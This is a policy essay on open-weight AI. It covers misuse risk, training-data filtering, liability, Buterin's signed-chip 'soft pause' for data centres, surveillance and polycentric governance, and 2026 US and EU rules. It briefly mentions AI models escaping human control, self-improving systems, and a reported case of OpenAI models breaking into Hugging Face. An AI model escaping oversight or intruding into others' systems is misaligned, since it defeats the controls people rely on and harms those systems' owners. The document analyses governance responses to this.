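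The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that biosecurity currently favours offence and that AI may increase this advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains how attackers could have the advantage even if defenders have better models. Designing a toxic molecule may be easier than designing its cure, so a very strong model could fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

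### Models that never learned the dangerous parts

Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo this training. A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which automatic filters had removed documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models had much less knowledge of that subject and did about as well as unfiltered models on everything else. They were also more than ten times as resistant as models with other safeguards to later attempts to teach them the missing material.

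This is one of the most useful results for anyone who wants both open weights and safety, because filtering protects people without monitoring users. But it has two serious limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in the conversation, so filtering works best when the information is also hard to find. The models were also tiny by current standards, with less than a hundredth as many parameters as Meta's Muse Spark Open, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

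Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. Most people never need to know anything specific to biological weapons, so leaving that knowledge out makes a model little less useful. In computer security, attackers and a system's owners use the same knowledge to find flaws, so a model that had never learned about software flaws would have been no use to Hugging Face.

### More compute and a good record

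Zuckerberg's main answer to misuse is that defenders will have more compute and sometimes better models. That is true of governments and the largest companies but not of the 15 people at the PHP Foundation, although a company such as Meta could lend them compute and probably should.

Extra compute helps most when thinking is the slow part of the job, which it often isn't. In January 2020 Moderna, an American drug company, settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after trials in tens of thousands of people, so unlimited compute for the design would have saved at most two days. Zuckerberg wants regulators to approve treatments faster for this reason, but factories would still have to make the doses and people would have to agree to take them.

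Defenders also can't count on having a better model in a field where performance is near its ceiling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that the outcome then depends on whether the capability helps attackers more than defenders.

Zuckerberg's practical proposals are more cautious than his theory. He wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models during training, and to lend it engineers, so that it can find and repair flaws in critical systems before the models are released publicly. This is effectively an adaptation buffer. He is reluctant to extend it beyond the training run because he thinks delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. A month or two of early access could be very valuable for power stations and banks that have staff ready to act, but it would do little for vaccines or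 air filters.

On biology, he also writes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because there is no money in it. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". Meanwhile, he would put more effort into controlling dangerous materials than into restricting knowledge. This is sensible because materials are easier to control than downloaded files.

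The record is evidence, and people who predicted disaster from earlier technologies have often been wrong, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Even if the risk of an engineered pandemic had been 5 per cent in each of the last 50 years, there would still have been about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none. And for most of that time only a small number of trained people could have attempted one, so the record is mainly evidence about them.

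Waiting for examples of harm is reasonable when the first harms are likely to be small. It has worked for software, where defenders learn from each attack, and it might work for poisons. A contagious virus is different because the first successful attack could also be the worst. If someone releases one with the help of a downloaded Meta model, Meta can adjust its strategy for the next model, but it can't recall the downloaded model or the virus.

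## Who stops a catastrophe in a decentralised order?

Any plan for acting when the defences are failing has to settle who declares the emergency, who enforces the response, and who can remove the enforcers if they abuse their power. Zuckerberg and Buterin both keep some central authority for emergencies. Zuckerberg leaves it with national governments, while Buterin would split it among international bodies that could do little except call a halt.

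### Zuckerberg relies on the government

Zuckerberg's plan to give the police and the army more compute than criminals follows how free societies already handle dangerous tools. In Meta's August letter, he notes that citizens may own things that can hurt people, but the authorities have more weapons and gather more intelligence. He accepts that the government, besides seeing new models early, may need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems".

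He also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who try to misuse their models. This is hard to reconcile with the private mode he promises, because Meta can't report a conversation it can't read. An agent on the user's device could look for dangerous requests and alert the police, but then the mode would hardly be private. Someone who runs Muse Glimmer offline could also remove the check.

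His plan to limit dangerous materials is more practical. Someone who wants to build a virus will probably need made-to-order DNA, which companies sell by post. Many of these companies check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. But in a test that MIT researchers reported in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Better screening would help a great deal. It probably needs a law, because suppliers that skip the check have lower costs. Other countries need to pass the same law, because DNA is easy to post abroad.

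Zuckerberg says least about what happens if all this fails. He would change strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, but he doesn't say who would decide, how much harm would be enough or what the new strategy might be. He is equally vague about AI systems that improve themselves, writing that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if they notice harmful behaviour. A company could stop releasing weights and a government could ban new releases, but if they haven't agreed beforehand what evidence would make them act, they may spend the first weeks of an emergency arguing about it.

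In practice, the American government would probably declare the emergency and enforce the response, with help from a few companies. American voters can remove that government, which is an advantage over rule by a company, but people in other countries would have no vote. Zuckerberg himself warns of government tyranny and proposes to counter it by giving individuals private, capable agents. Those agents might restrain a government with ordinary powers, but his proposals would give the government the best models and far more compute than its citizens have.

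### Buterin starts with liability

Buterin avoided the question in 2023, apart from vaguely asking people not to build risky forms of superintelligence. Buterin (2025) asks what rules he would support if the danger were very great and only five years away (*A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of *d/acc: one year later*).

Buterin distrusts ordinary safety rules for two reasons. First, they go out of date. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Buterin did not think it threatened open source, but soon afterwards DeepSeek reported training a strong model for about $6 million, far below that threshold. Second, governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a catastrophe with superintelligence.

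Liability avoids the first problem because a court can ask who caused the harm without having to predict the technology. Buterin considers liability for the user, the company that runs the model for her, and the developer, and he prefers user liability. A user who has to pay for harm her agent causes will want one that does what she asks. Bitcoinist quotes Buterin as saying that user liability creates "a strong pressure to do AI in what I consider the right way", by which he means tools that extend a person's thinking instead of agents that pursue their own ends.

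Many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, so Buterin would also hold companies liable. He accepts that this is harder with open-weight models, where the developer has no control over what people do. He compares the difference to a tax on control. A company may build something it can't control, but if it keeps control, it must use some of it for the public's purposes. A developer could escape the tax by publishing the weights, even when the model is dangerous. Buterin thought this would matter little because the most powerful models would probably stay closed, but it matters more now that open models are only a few months behind.

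His most original idea is to make people liable if an AI system hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that ran an unsupported version of PHP would then have a strong reason to replace it. Liability would encourage repairs, which better bug-finding tools can't guarantee, but a small clinic might go bankrupt over a flaw it had never heard of.

Liability works badly when the damage is greater than anyone can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $20 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $5 billion a year on a precaution that removed the risk, although the precaution would prevent four times that much expected harm.

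A legislature could require insurance or impose large penalties for accidents that could easily have been much worse, as the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed. These measures would give companies more reason to prevent accidents. But they would not deter a user who expects to die in his own attack, and a court could not stop a pandemic once it had begun.

### A weekly permit for every data centre

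If liability were not enough, Buterin would choose a "soft pause" button that would let the world cut available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks one year of work in "wartime mode" could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. Governments could begin by registering AI hardware and checking its location, but he prefers a method based on digital signatures.

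A digital signature is a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. The scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers put a secure chip in every industrial AI machine. The chip holds the public keys of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
2. Each week, all three bodies sign a message that, in effect, allows every machine to run for another week.
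3. They publish their signatures, and operators pass them to their machines.
4. Each chip checks the signatures and the date, and lets its machine keep running.
5. If even one signature is missing when the week ends, the machines stop.

Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* describes the scheme as needing "up to three" signatures, but the scheme in Buterin's essay requires all three, so any one body can stop the machines by withholding its signature.

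The scheme is all-or-nothing because the signed message doesn't identify any particular machine. A signature that works in one data centre works in all of them, so the signers can't switch off a rival's machines and leave a friend's running. They could still try to cheat by secretly giving their signatures to one army and telling everyone else that there were none that week. Buterin therefore suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where everyone could use them.

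This is Buterin's answer to the problem of military exemptions. A legislature can easily exempt its army from a law, but it can't exempt it from needing the signature. An army could still remove the chips or build machines without them, and Buterin would rely on random inspections to catch this. Inspections would be hardest in countries that make their own chips, which are also the countries most able to build a superintelligence.

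Buterin also wants the limits to apply equally to everyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then make China agree to limit its hardware. Buterin replied that this risked combining the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. He would rather have countries do the "hard work of actually trying to cooperate" (quoted in Bitcoinist).

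One critic told Buterin that the idea was naive without military enforcement, and that such enforcement clearly wouldn't happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. That is true, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection. A country that expects to win the AI race has little reason to accept the chips, so someone would have to force it to.

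The internet already uses something similar on a small scale. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, holds a ceremony every three months to prepare the signatures that let computers check the top level of the address system. At least three of the seven officers assigned to a site must take part. In February 2020 ICANN postponed a ceremony for several days because the lock on a safe jammed. The address system kept working because the earlier signatures were still valid. Two months later, when the pandemic made travel difficult, ICANN prepared nine months of signatures in advance.

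This is encouraging evidence that people can run such a system for years. But ICANN avoided trouble by preparing signatures early, and a pause button can't allow much advance signing. If the three bodies had already signed for the next nine months, they couldn't stop anything until those months had passed. Weekly permits would let them stop AI quickly, but a jammed lock could then shut down most of the world's AI.

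### Should two signatures be enough?

Suppose that each of the three bodies has a 5 per cent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, and that their mistakes are independent. If all three must sign, the chance of a needless stop is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent a year. If two signatures are enough, at least two bodies must wrongly refuse at once to cause a needless stop, and the chance falls to about 0.7 per cent a year.

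Now suppose there is a real emergency, and each body has a 30 per cent chance of signing anyway because it doubts the evidence or gives in to pressure. If the rule requires all three signatures, the machines keep running only if all three bodies make this mistake. If the rule requires two, they keep running if any two bodies make it.

| Signatures needed | Needless stop in a given year | Needed stop blocked |
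|---|---|---|
| All three | 14% | 3% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 22% |
| Any one | 0.01% | 66% |

If a real emergency comes once a century on average, requiring all three signatures instead of two causes about 70 needless stops for every needed stop that would otherwise be missed. That could be well worth accepting if a needless stop lasts a week and the emergency might kill billions of people. It would be much harder to justify if needless stops lasted for months, especially because the people they harmed would look for ways around the chips.

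The three bodies' mistakes will not really be independent. If they all rely on the same laboratories for evidence, a laboratory that hides a problem can fool them all at once. Some refusals to sign will also be deliberate, because a body that can stop the world's data centres every week can demand something in return for its signature each time. A veto in Buterin's scheme switches the machines off, whereas a veto in the United Nations Security Council blocks action and leaves things as they were.

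The pause also has no fixed end. Buterin wants it to last a year or two, but under the signature rule it lasts as long as one body refuses to sign. *Decentralization does not lose commerciality* (Buterin, 2026) cites the dictators of ancient Rome as an example of emergency power with strict limits. A Roman dictator traditionally served at most six months, and that limit worked for centuries, until Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC and Julius Caesar took the office for life in 44 BC. Engineers could make the limit on a pause more reliable by having the chips resume work after two years whatever the signers want, but then an AI developer could just wait for the pause to end.

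Someone must also be able to replace a signer that becomes corrupt or loses its key. If nobody can change the keys in the chips, one lost key could stop every machine permanently. If two signers can vote to replace the third, they can remove it when it refuses to sign, so two signatures are effectively enough. If the chip manufacturer can change the keys, it can decide whether the machines run. Buterin's essay doesn't choose among these arrangements.

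### What the pause could stop

The button would take years to install. Epoch AI reports that newly sold AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. If the world's total stock grows at the same rate and every new machine has the chip from today, older machines will still provide half of the capacity after nine months, 10 per cent after about two and a half years and 1 per cent after five. Buterin was asking what to do if superintelligence were five years away, so governments would have to agree on the chips almost immediately.

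At that growth rate, a 90 per cent cut would set the world's compute back about two and a half years, and a 99 per cent cut would set it back five. That could slow a dangerous training run a great deal, but researchers would keep improving their methods on the remaining hardware. Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary, because he expects laptops to do what supercomputers could do five years earlier.

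He deliberately exempts consumer hardware because he doesn't want spy chips in people's laptops. He also thinks the nuisance of fetching new signatures every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme. This is a good protection for ordinary people's freedom, but the pause would not stop someone with a downloaded model on a home computer from getting help with a virus. It would, however, switch off the data centres that scientists were using to design the vaccine, so defenders would lose most of the extra compute that Zuckerberg counts on.

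So the pause suits one kind of emergency, in which a very large AI system is escaping human control or a developer is about to build one, but it is poorly suited to a pandemic.

Goertzel, another decentralist, hopes to build the limits into the AI itself. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he discusses a decentralised network of computers that together run one AI. He worries that someone could copy a small part of the network and use it to make a harmful AGI. He proposes making multi-party computation part of how the AI thinks, so that several computers calculate something together without any of them seeing all the data. A stolen part would then be of little use alone, much as in Buterin's transparent sandbox. This might protect Goertzel's network, but it wouldn't protect an ordinary open-weight model, because anyone who downloads one has the whole model.

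### Bostrom's alternative: watch everyone

Nick Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world is preventive policing that would extend into people's homes. It requires a state that can reliably stop anyone who begins to prepare a catastrophic attack. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers interpret the recordings in real time, and if they detect something suspicious, an officer looks at the recording and can send the police. For dangers from states, he adds global governance strong enough to make every country comply.

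Bostrom says the world might need this if it discovers a sufficiently dangerous technology, and he discusses the risk of tyranny at length. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. This is very close to Buterin's three signers, although Bostrom's parties would share control of a far more intrusive system.

Even an accurate system would raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one person in ten million wants to commit mass murder, there are about 800 such people among the world's eight billion. A system that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000 would flag eight million of them, or 10,000 for each would-be murderer. Officers could clear most of them after a short look at the recordings, but they would have to look into the private lives of innocent people to do it.

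Buterin rejects the freedom tag in his 2025 essay because a central authority can be the source of the danger. He points to Covid, which he thinks may have come from government-funded research, and to the World Health Organization's long reluctance to accept that the virus was airborne. Scientists still dispute where Covid came from, but the WHO example is fair. It is a reason to doubt that a central authority would recognise an emergency promptly, but a weaker reason to reject central enforcement once everyone has recognised one.

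His deeper objection is that the tag would stop citizens from removing an abusive government. To do that, they have to meet, plan and persuade soldiers to join them. If the government can stop terrorists from organising by recording every conversation, it can also find these citizens before they have finished planning.

### Ostrom's alternative: many small authorities

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who managed shared pastures, forests and water without a private owner or a central ruler. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it.

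Ostrom favoured *polycentric* governance, in which many overlapping authorities each make rules for matters they can handle. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) identifies conditions shared by lasting arrangements for managing a common resource. People knew who was entitled to use the resource, and most users could help change the rules. The monitors answered to the users. Penalties started small and rose for repeated offences, users could settle disputes cheaply, and higher levels of government let them organise themselves.

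These conditions are quite realistic for the companies that train frontier models. There are only a few of them, they know one another, and their data centres are too large to hide easily. They could agree on safety tests, pay inspectors and set penalties that begin with a small fine for a late report. Such an agreement could also provide the mutual checking that Plan C needs.

The conditions are unrealistic for people with downloaded models, because nobody knows who all the users are and they work in private. Small penalties make sense in Törbel because one extra cow does little damage and an owner who is fined will probably behave the next year, but a first offence with an engineered virus may be catastrophic.

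Ostrom thought some problems were too large for small groups to manage, so she wanted larger authorities for larger problems, with smaller authorities nested inside them. Buterin likewise lists subsidiarity among the ways to keep governments under control. Subsidiarity is the principle that the most local institution able to solve a problem should handle it. No town can stop a pandemic alone, so under this principle the job falls to an international body.

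### Votes, tokens and bets

Most collective decisions are less urgent. People might have to decide which tests a model must pass, or how to divide publicly owned compute. Cryptocurrency projects have spent years testing new ways to decide things collectively, with real money at stake.

The most common method is token voting, in which each coin carries one vote. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis examined ten large projects that used it and found that less than 1 per cent of holders had 90 per cent of the voting power. Turnout is also often low. In July 2024 a group of investors in Compound, a lending service, proposed moving about $24 million from its treasury into a fund they had set up. They won by 682,191 votes to 633,636, but gave up the plan after other holders protested and negotiated with them. Holders had voted with only about 13 per cent of all Compound tokens, whereas turnout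 in Swiss federal referendums is usually a little under half.

Token voting is even worse in an emergency. Beanstalk, another cryptocurrency project, had an emergency procedure that let two-thirds of the votes approve a change after one day. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to acquire the necessary votes, and approved his own proposal to empty the project's funds. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. A longer delay would have prevented this but made the procedure useless for emergencies.

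Quadratic voting is designed to measure how strongly people care. Each voter receives the same number of credits, and casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits, so ten votes take 100. A passionate minority can therefore win on the issue it cares about most, but has to give up influence elsewhere. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to choose their spending priorities. Each member had 100 credits, and an equal pay bill came first.

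That worked because the party knew who its members were. On the open internet, someone with 100 credits could split them among 100 fake accounts and cast 100 votes instead of ten. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to check that each voter is a different person, such as the passport proofs that Buterin supports. Governments issue the passports, so even this method relies on a central authority.

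Prediction markets could help decide whether a danger is serious enough to justify action, but it is hard to use a market price to trigger that action automatically. Suppose the machines stop when traders put the chance of a disaster above 50 per cent. If the stop prevents the disaster, everyone who bet on the disaster loses, so traders who foresee this will not push the price that high. Separate markets on what happens with a pause and without one would reduce the problem, with bets refunded in the market for the option not chosen. Neither market can reward a correct prediction that civilisation will end, because no traders would be left to pay.

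Someone also has to declare what happened. In March 2025, traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States by the end of the month. The market paid out as if it had, although there was no signed deal. Polymarket leaves disputed results to holders of a token called UMA, and one of them reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. If one large holder can have so much influence over a ruling on whether two governments have signed a document, token holders shouldn't decide whether a superintelligence has escaped.

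These methods are useful for setting priorities and gathering information before a decision. They work poorly for declaring emergencies, because speed makes them easier to capture. Even in one of the better examples, the vote over The DAO's stolen ether, the network took 33 days to act. An epidemic that doubles every three days would grow about 2,000-fold in that time.

### Does this bring the ruler back?

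Critics can fairly say that decentralists bring back central authority as soon as things become dangerous. But the proposals give that authority very different amounts of power, and they differ most in how people could take the power back.

| Proposal | Who declares an emergency? | Who enforces the response? | Who can remove the enforcers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government with more compute | National leaders | Police, army and AI companies | That country's voters |
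| Liability | Nobody, because courts act after the harm | Courts | Legislatures, with difficulty |
| Hardware pause | Any one of three signers | Secure chips and inspectors | Not settled |
| Preventive policing | Officials with access to the recordings | Police | Voters, if the officials still allow a free election |
| Polycentric governance | The members | Monitors who answer to them | The members |

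The charge of inconsistency is weak against Buterin because he has never opposed all authority. He argues in his essay on the balance of power that a government should make the rules without becoming a player in the game. He also wants governments to use their power against concentration. He supports the American attempt to ban non-compete agreements, which stop employees from taking their skills to a rival, and suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology.

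His best reply is that a narrow, shared veto is different from rule. The three signers could stop the machines, but they couldn't read anyone's messages, choose what a model learns or keep a superintelligence for themselves. A corrupt signer could do a great deal of economic damage, but a corrupt official in charge of Bostrom's tags could find and arrest every opponent, and a corrupt president with the first use of every frontier model might never have to leave office. Zuckerberg can't use this reply, because his plan would give governments the strongest AI, not just the power to stop it.

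A veto can still become something like rule if its holder can sell it. The all-or-nothing design discourages this, because a country that persuades a signer to refuse also loses its own data centres. But the losses would be very unequal, because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and most countries have almost none. A government with few data centres could cause a stop while losing little itself, and ask for a lot in return for ending it.

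Creating the veto also requires much broader power than the veto itself confers. Someone has to persuade or force every major chip maker to install the secure chips, inspect data centres in reluctant countries, and punish those that cheat. If the great powers agree, they can share this work and no single ruler is needed. If one refuses, the others must either give up the pause or impose it, and a coalition able to impose it on a great power could also impose many other things.

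## How do governments treat open-weight models now?

Neither the European Union nor the United States bans open-weight models or has anything like Buterin's pause button. As of December 2026, EU law exempts many developers of open models from some paperwork, for models up to a certain size. Congress has not passed a general AI law, but American officials spent much of the summer considering limits on Chinese open models.

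### Before release and after it

A government can order the developer of a closed model to cut off access if the model seems dangerous. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models, Mythos and Fable, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026). A similar order would do little to restrict an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

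Governments have the most control over an open model before its release, when they can require tests or limit the chips available to train it. After release, they have to regulate the companies that host the model and the people who use it. Rules for hosts can greatly affect ordinary businesses, because most of them rent access from a well-known cloud company, but a criminal can avoid these rules by finding a copy elsewhere and running it privately.

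American legislators have repeatedly run into the problem that developers can't shut down copies of a model they don't control. In 2024 California's legislature narrowed SB 1047's shutdown requirement to the copies developers controlled, and the governor vetoed the bill anyway. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system that cost over $100 million to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

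Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that the bill effectively exempts open weights because it covers only hosted systems. He supports the bill, but notes that open models get special treatment because nobody can switch them off.

### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act has put duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations. The guidelines contain open-source exemptions, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*.

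Developers normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They are exempt if they publish the weights and basic information about the model and license it for anyone to use, change and share. They still need a policy for complying with copyright law and a public summary of the training data. This division is sensible because outsiders can study a published model but can't tell from its weights what data it was trained on.

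To qualify, a model must have an open licence. The Commission does not accept licences that forbid commercial use or impose extra conditions on companies with many users, as Llama's did. Meta's Muse Glimmer should qualify because its Apache 2.0 licence has no such conditions. Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify because of its "limited commercial terms".

The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Commission presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and it can also designate a smaller model because of its abilities. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Commission can also ask a developer to recall a model, but a developer that has published the weights can take down only its own copy.

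### American federal and state rules

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open weights. It said that open models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers worldwide might adopt them as standards, and the administration wanted those standards to be American. The plan left the decision to release weights to developers and proposed helping start-ups and academics get compute. It offered little guidance on what to do if the best open models were Chinese.

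In early June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. PPC Land describes the order as reviving a safety review he had abolished 17 months earlier. By the end of July the White House had sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft testing framework, which Mowshowitz expected to be mandatory in practice. A review before release is especially useful for open-weight models because the developer can still hold the weights back, but a Chinese laboratory has little reason to volunteer for one.

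The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House on 23 July. It would apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every developer covered would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Larger companies would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, and the largest would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

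The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, does not exempt open developers. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" to a model. A company that had sold access to a closed model and later released its weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2, would have to report on the model's risks again if the model was large enough. This is a good rule, because the risks change when users can remove the safeguards.

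The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. Such an order could stop a release but could not retract weights that had already been published.

Mowshowitz describes an early critic who accepted that the bill would not kill open source but called it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. But as introduced, the bill only lets the regulator raise them, so any change would cover fewer developers. Mowshowitz replies more broadly that no law can let people publish any open model, whatever the government thinks of it, and also deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right, although such a law could still deal with some of those risks, such as a hosted system that escapes control.

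Several states have acted before Congress. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model, and those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't exempt open weights, but it mainly requires disclosure and doesn't require permission to release a model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Trahan's office lists a similar Illinois law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the main duties in the June draft of the federal bill largely mirrored these state laws.

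Such thresholds may miss the most important open models. Based on Epoch AI's training compute estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, the rules would apply as follows.

| Threshold (operations) | What it triggers | Kimi K2.5, open (5.8 × 10²⁴) | GPT-5, closed (about 6 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | No | Yes |
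| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | No | No |

Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5, so a developer can approach a regulated model's abilities while staying well below the compute threshold that model crossed. Newer open models may be larger. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. At that rate, Muse Spark Open would have crossed the European threshold after about 40 trillion tokens, and would need about 400 trillion to cross the American one. The Commission can designate a model based on its abilities even if it falls below the compute threshold, but the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model by compute alone.

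### The dispute of July 2026

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

Officials had considered restricting Chinese open models before. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* relays a 20 July Axios report on several earlier plans. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that requires American companies to get a licence before dealing with listed firms. Another was to issue an official security warning. A third would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and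 accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared the plans would harm innovation had stopped them all, but some of those colleagues had since left.

Senior officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises the New York Times. Such a ban would have directly affected hosting.

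David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", according to PPC Land. On 22 July, more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration opposing a ban, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter that got most of the attention, came two days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that it had 25 signatories at first, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and Axios argued in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three relied on. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, and by 3 August there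 were more than 270.

### What the letter and Anthropic's reply argue

The signatories argue that open weights widen access to advanced AI, give customers control of their data and spread competition to chips, cloud services and applications. They accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that a few closed models would be "single points of failure".

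They ask the government to help researchers and start-ups get compute, to fund shared data and tests, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying. The letter never mentions China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it.

On 27 July Anthropic published a reply by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. He writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for conquest or repression. He argues that publishing the weights is irrelevant to that danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army.

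His second fear is misuse, where he thinks open-weight models may be riskier than closed ones. But he argues that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since this would be unlikely to affect terrorists and criminals. He instead proposes stricter controls on selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

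Amodei agrees with the signatories about access, customer control and, at least for some uses, competition. He disagrees that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. He writes that a model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing a defense would take years. He wants to settle such questions by testing models before release. The signatories prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", an approach with the same weakness as Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful examples.

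Amodei is right about biology, but his objection to a ban also applies to his own proposal for mandatory testing. Even if American law required tests, Moonshot could publish an untested model from Beijing, and a criminal could download it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, and he thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because an engineered pandemic would threaten China too.

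### Did Anthropic want a ban?

Some evidence supports the accusation. PPC Land reports that, according to one of Axios's sources, every three to five months leading laboratories or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open-source models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, denied taking part in any conversations with the administration about a ban.

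Amodei's denial and the Times report could both be true. He denies seeking a ban on open-weight models as a category, but he openly supports measures that would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to build good ones. A mandatory test could also effectively ban any model that failed it. So the public evidence shows that Anthropic wants restrictions that would affect some open developers, but not that it asked for a general ban.

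Both sides had money at stake. Cheaper Chinese models put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, while Microsoft and Google sell access to open models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) quotes Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, as saying that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone would welcome it.

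### What has happened since

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. The argument about testing continued. In August, Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

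According to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. Zhou sees a narrower policy forming from procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences. Anthropic, for example, has made it harder for customers to extract its models' reasoning.

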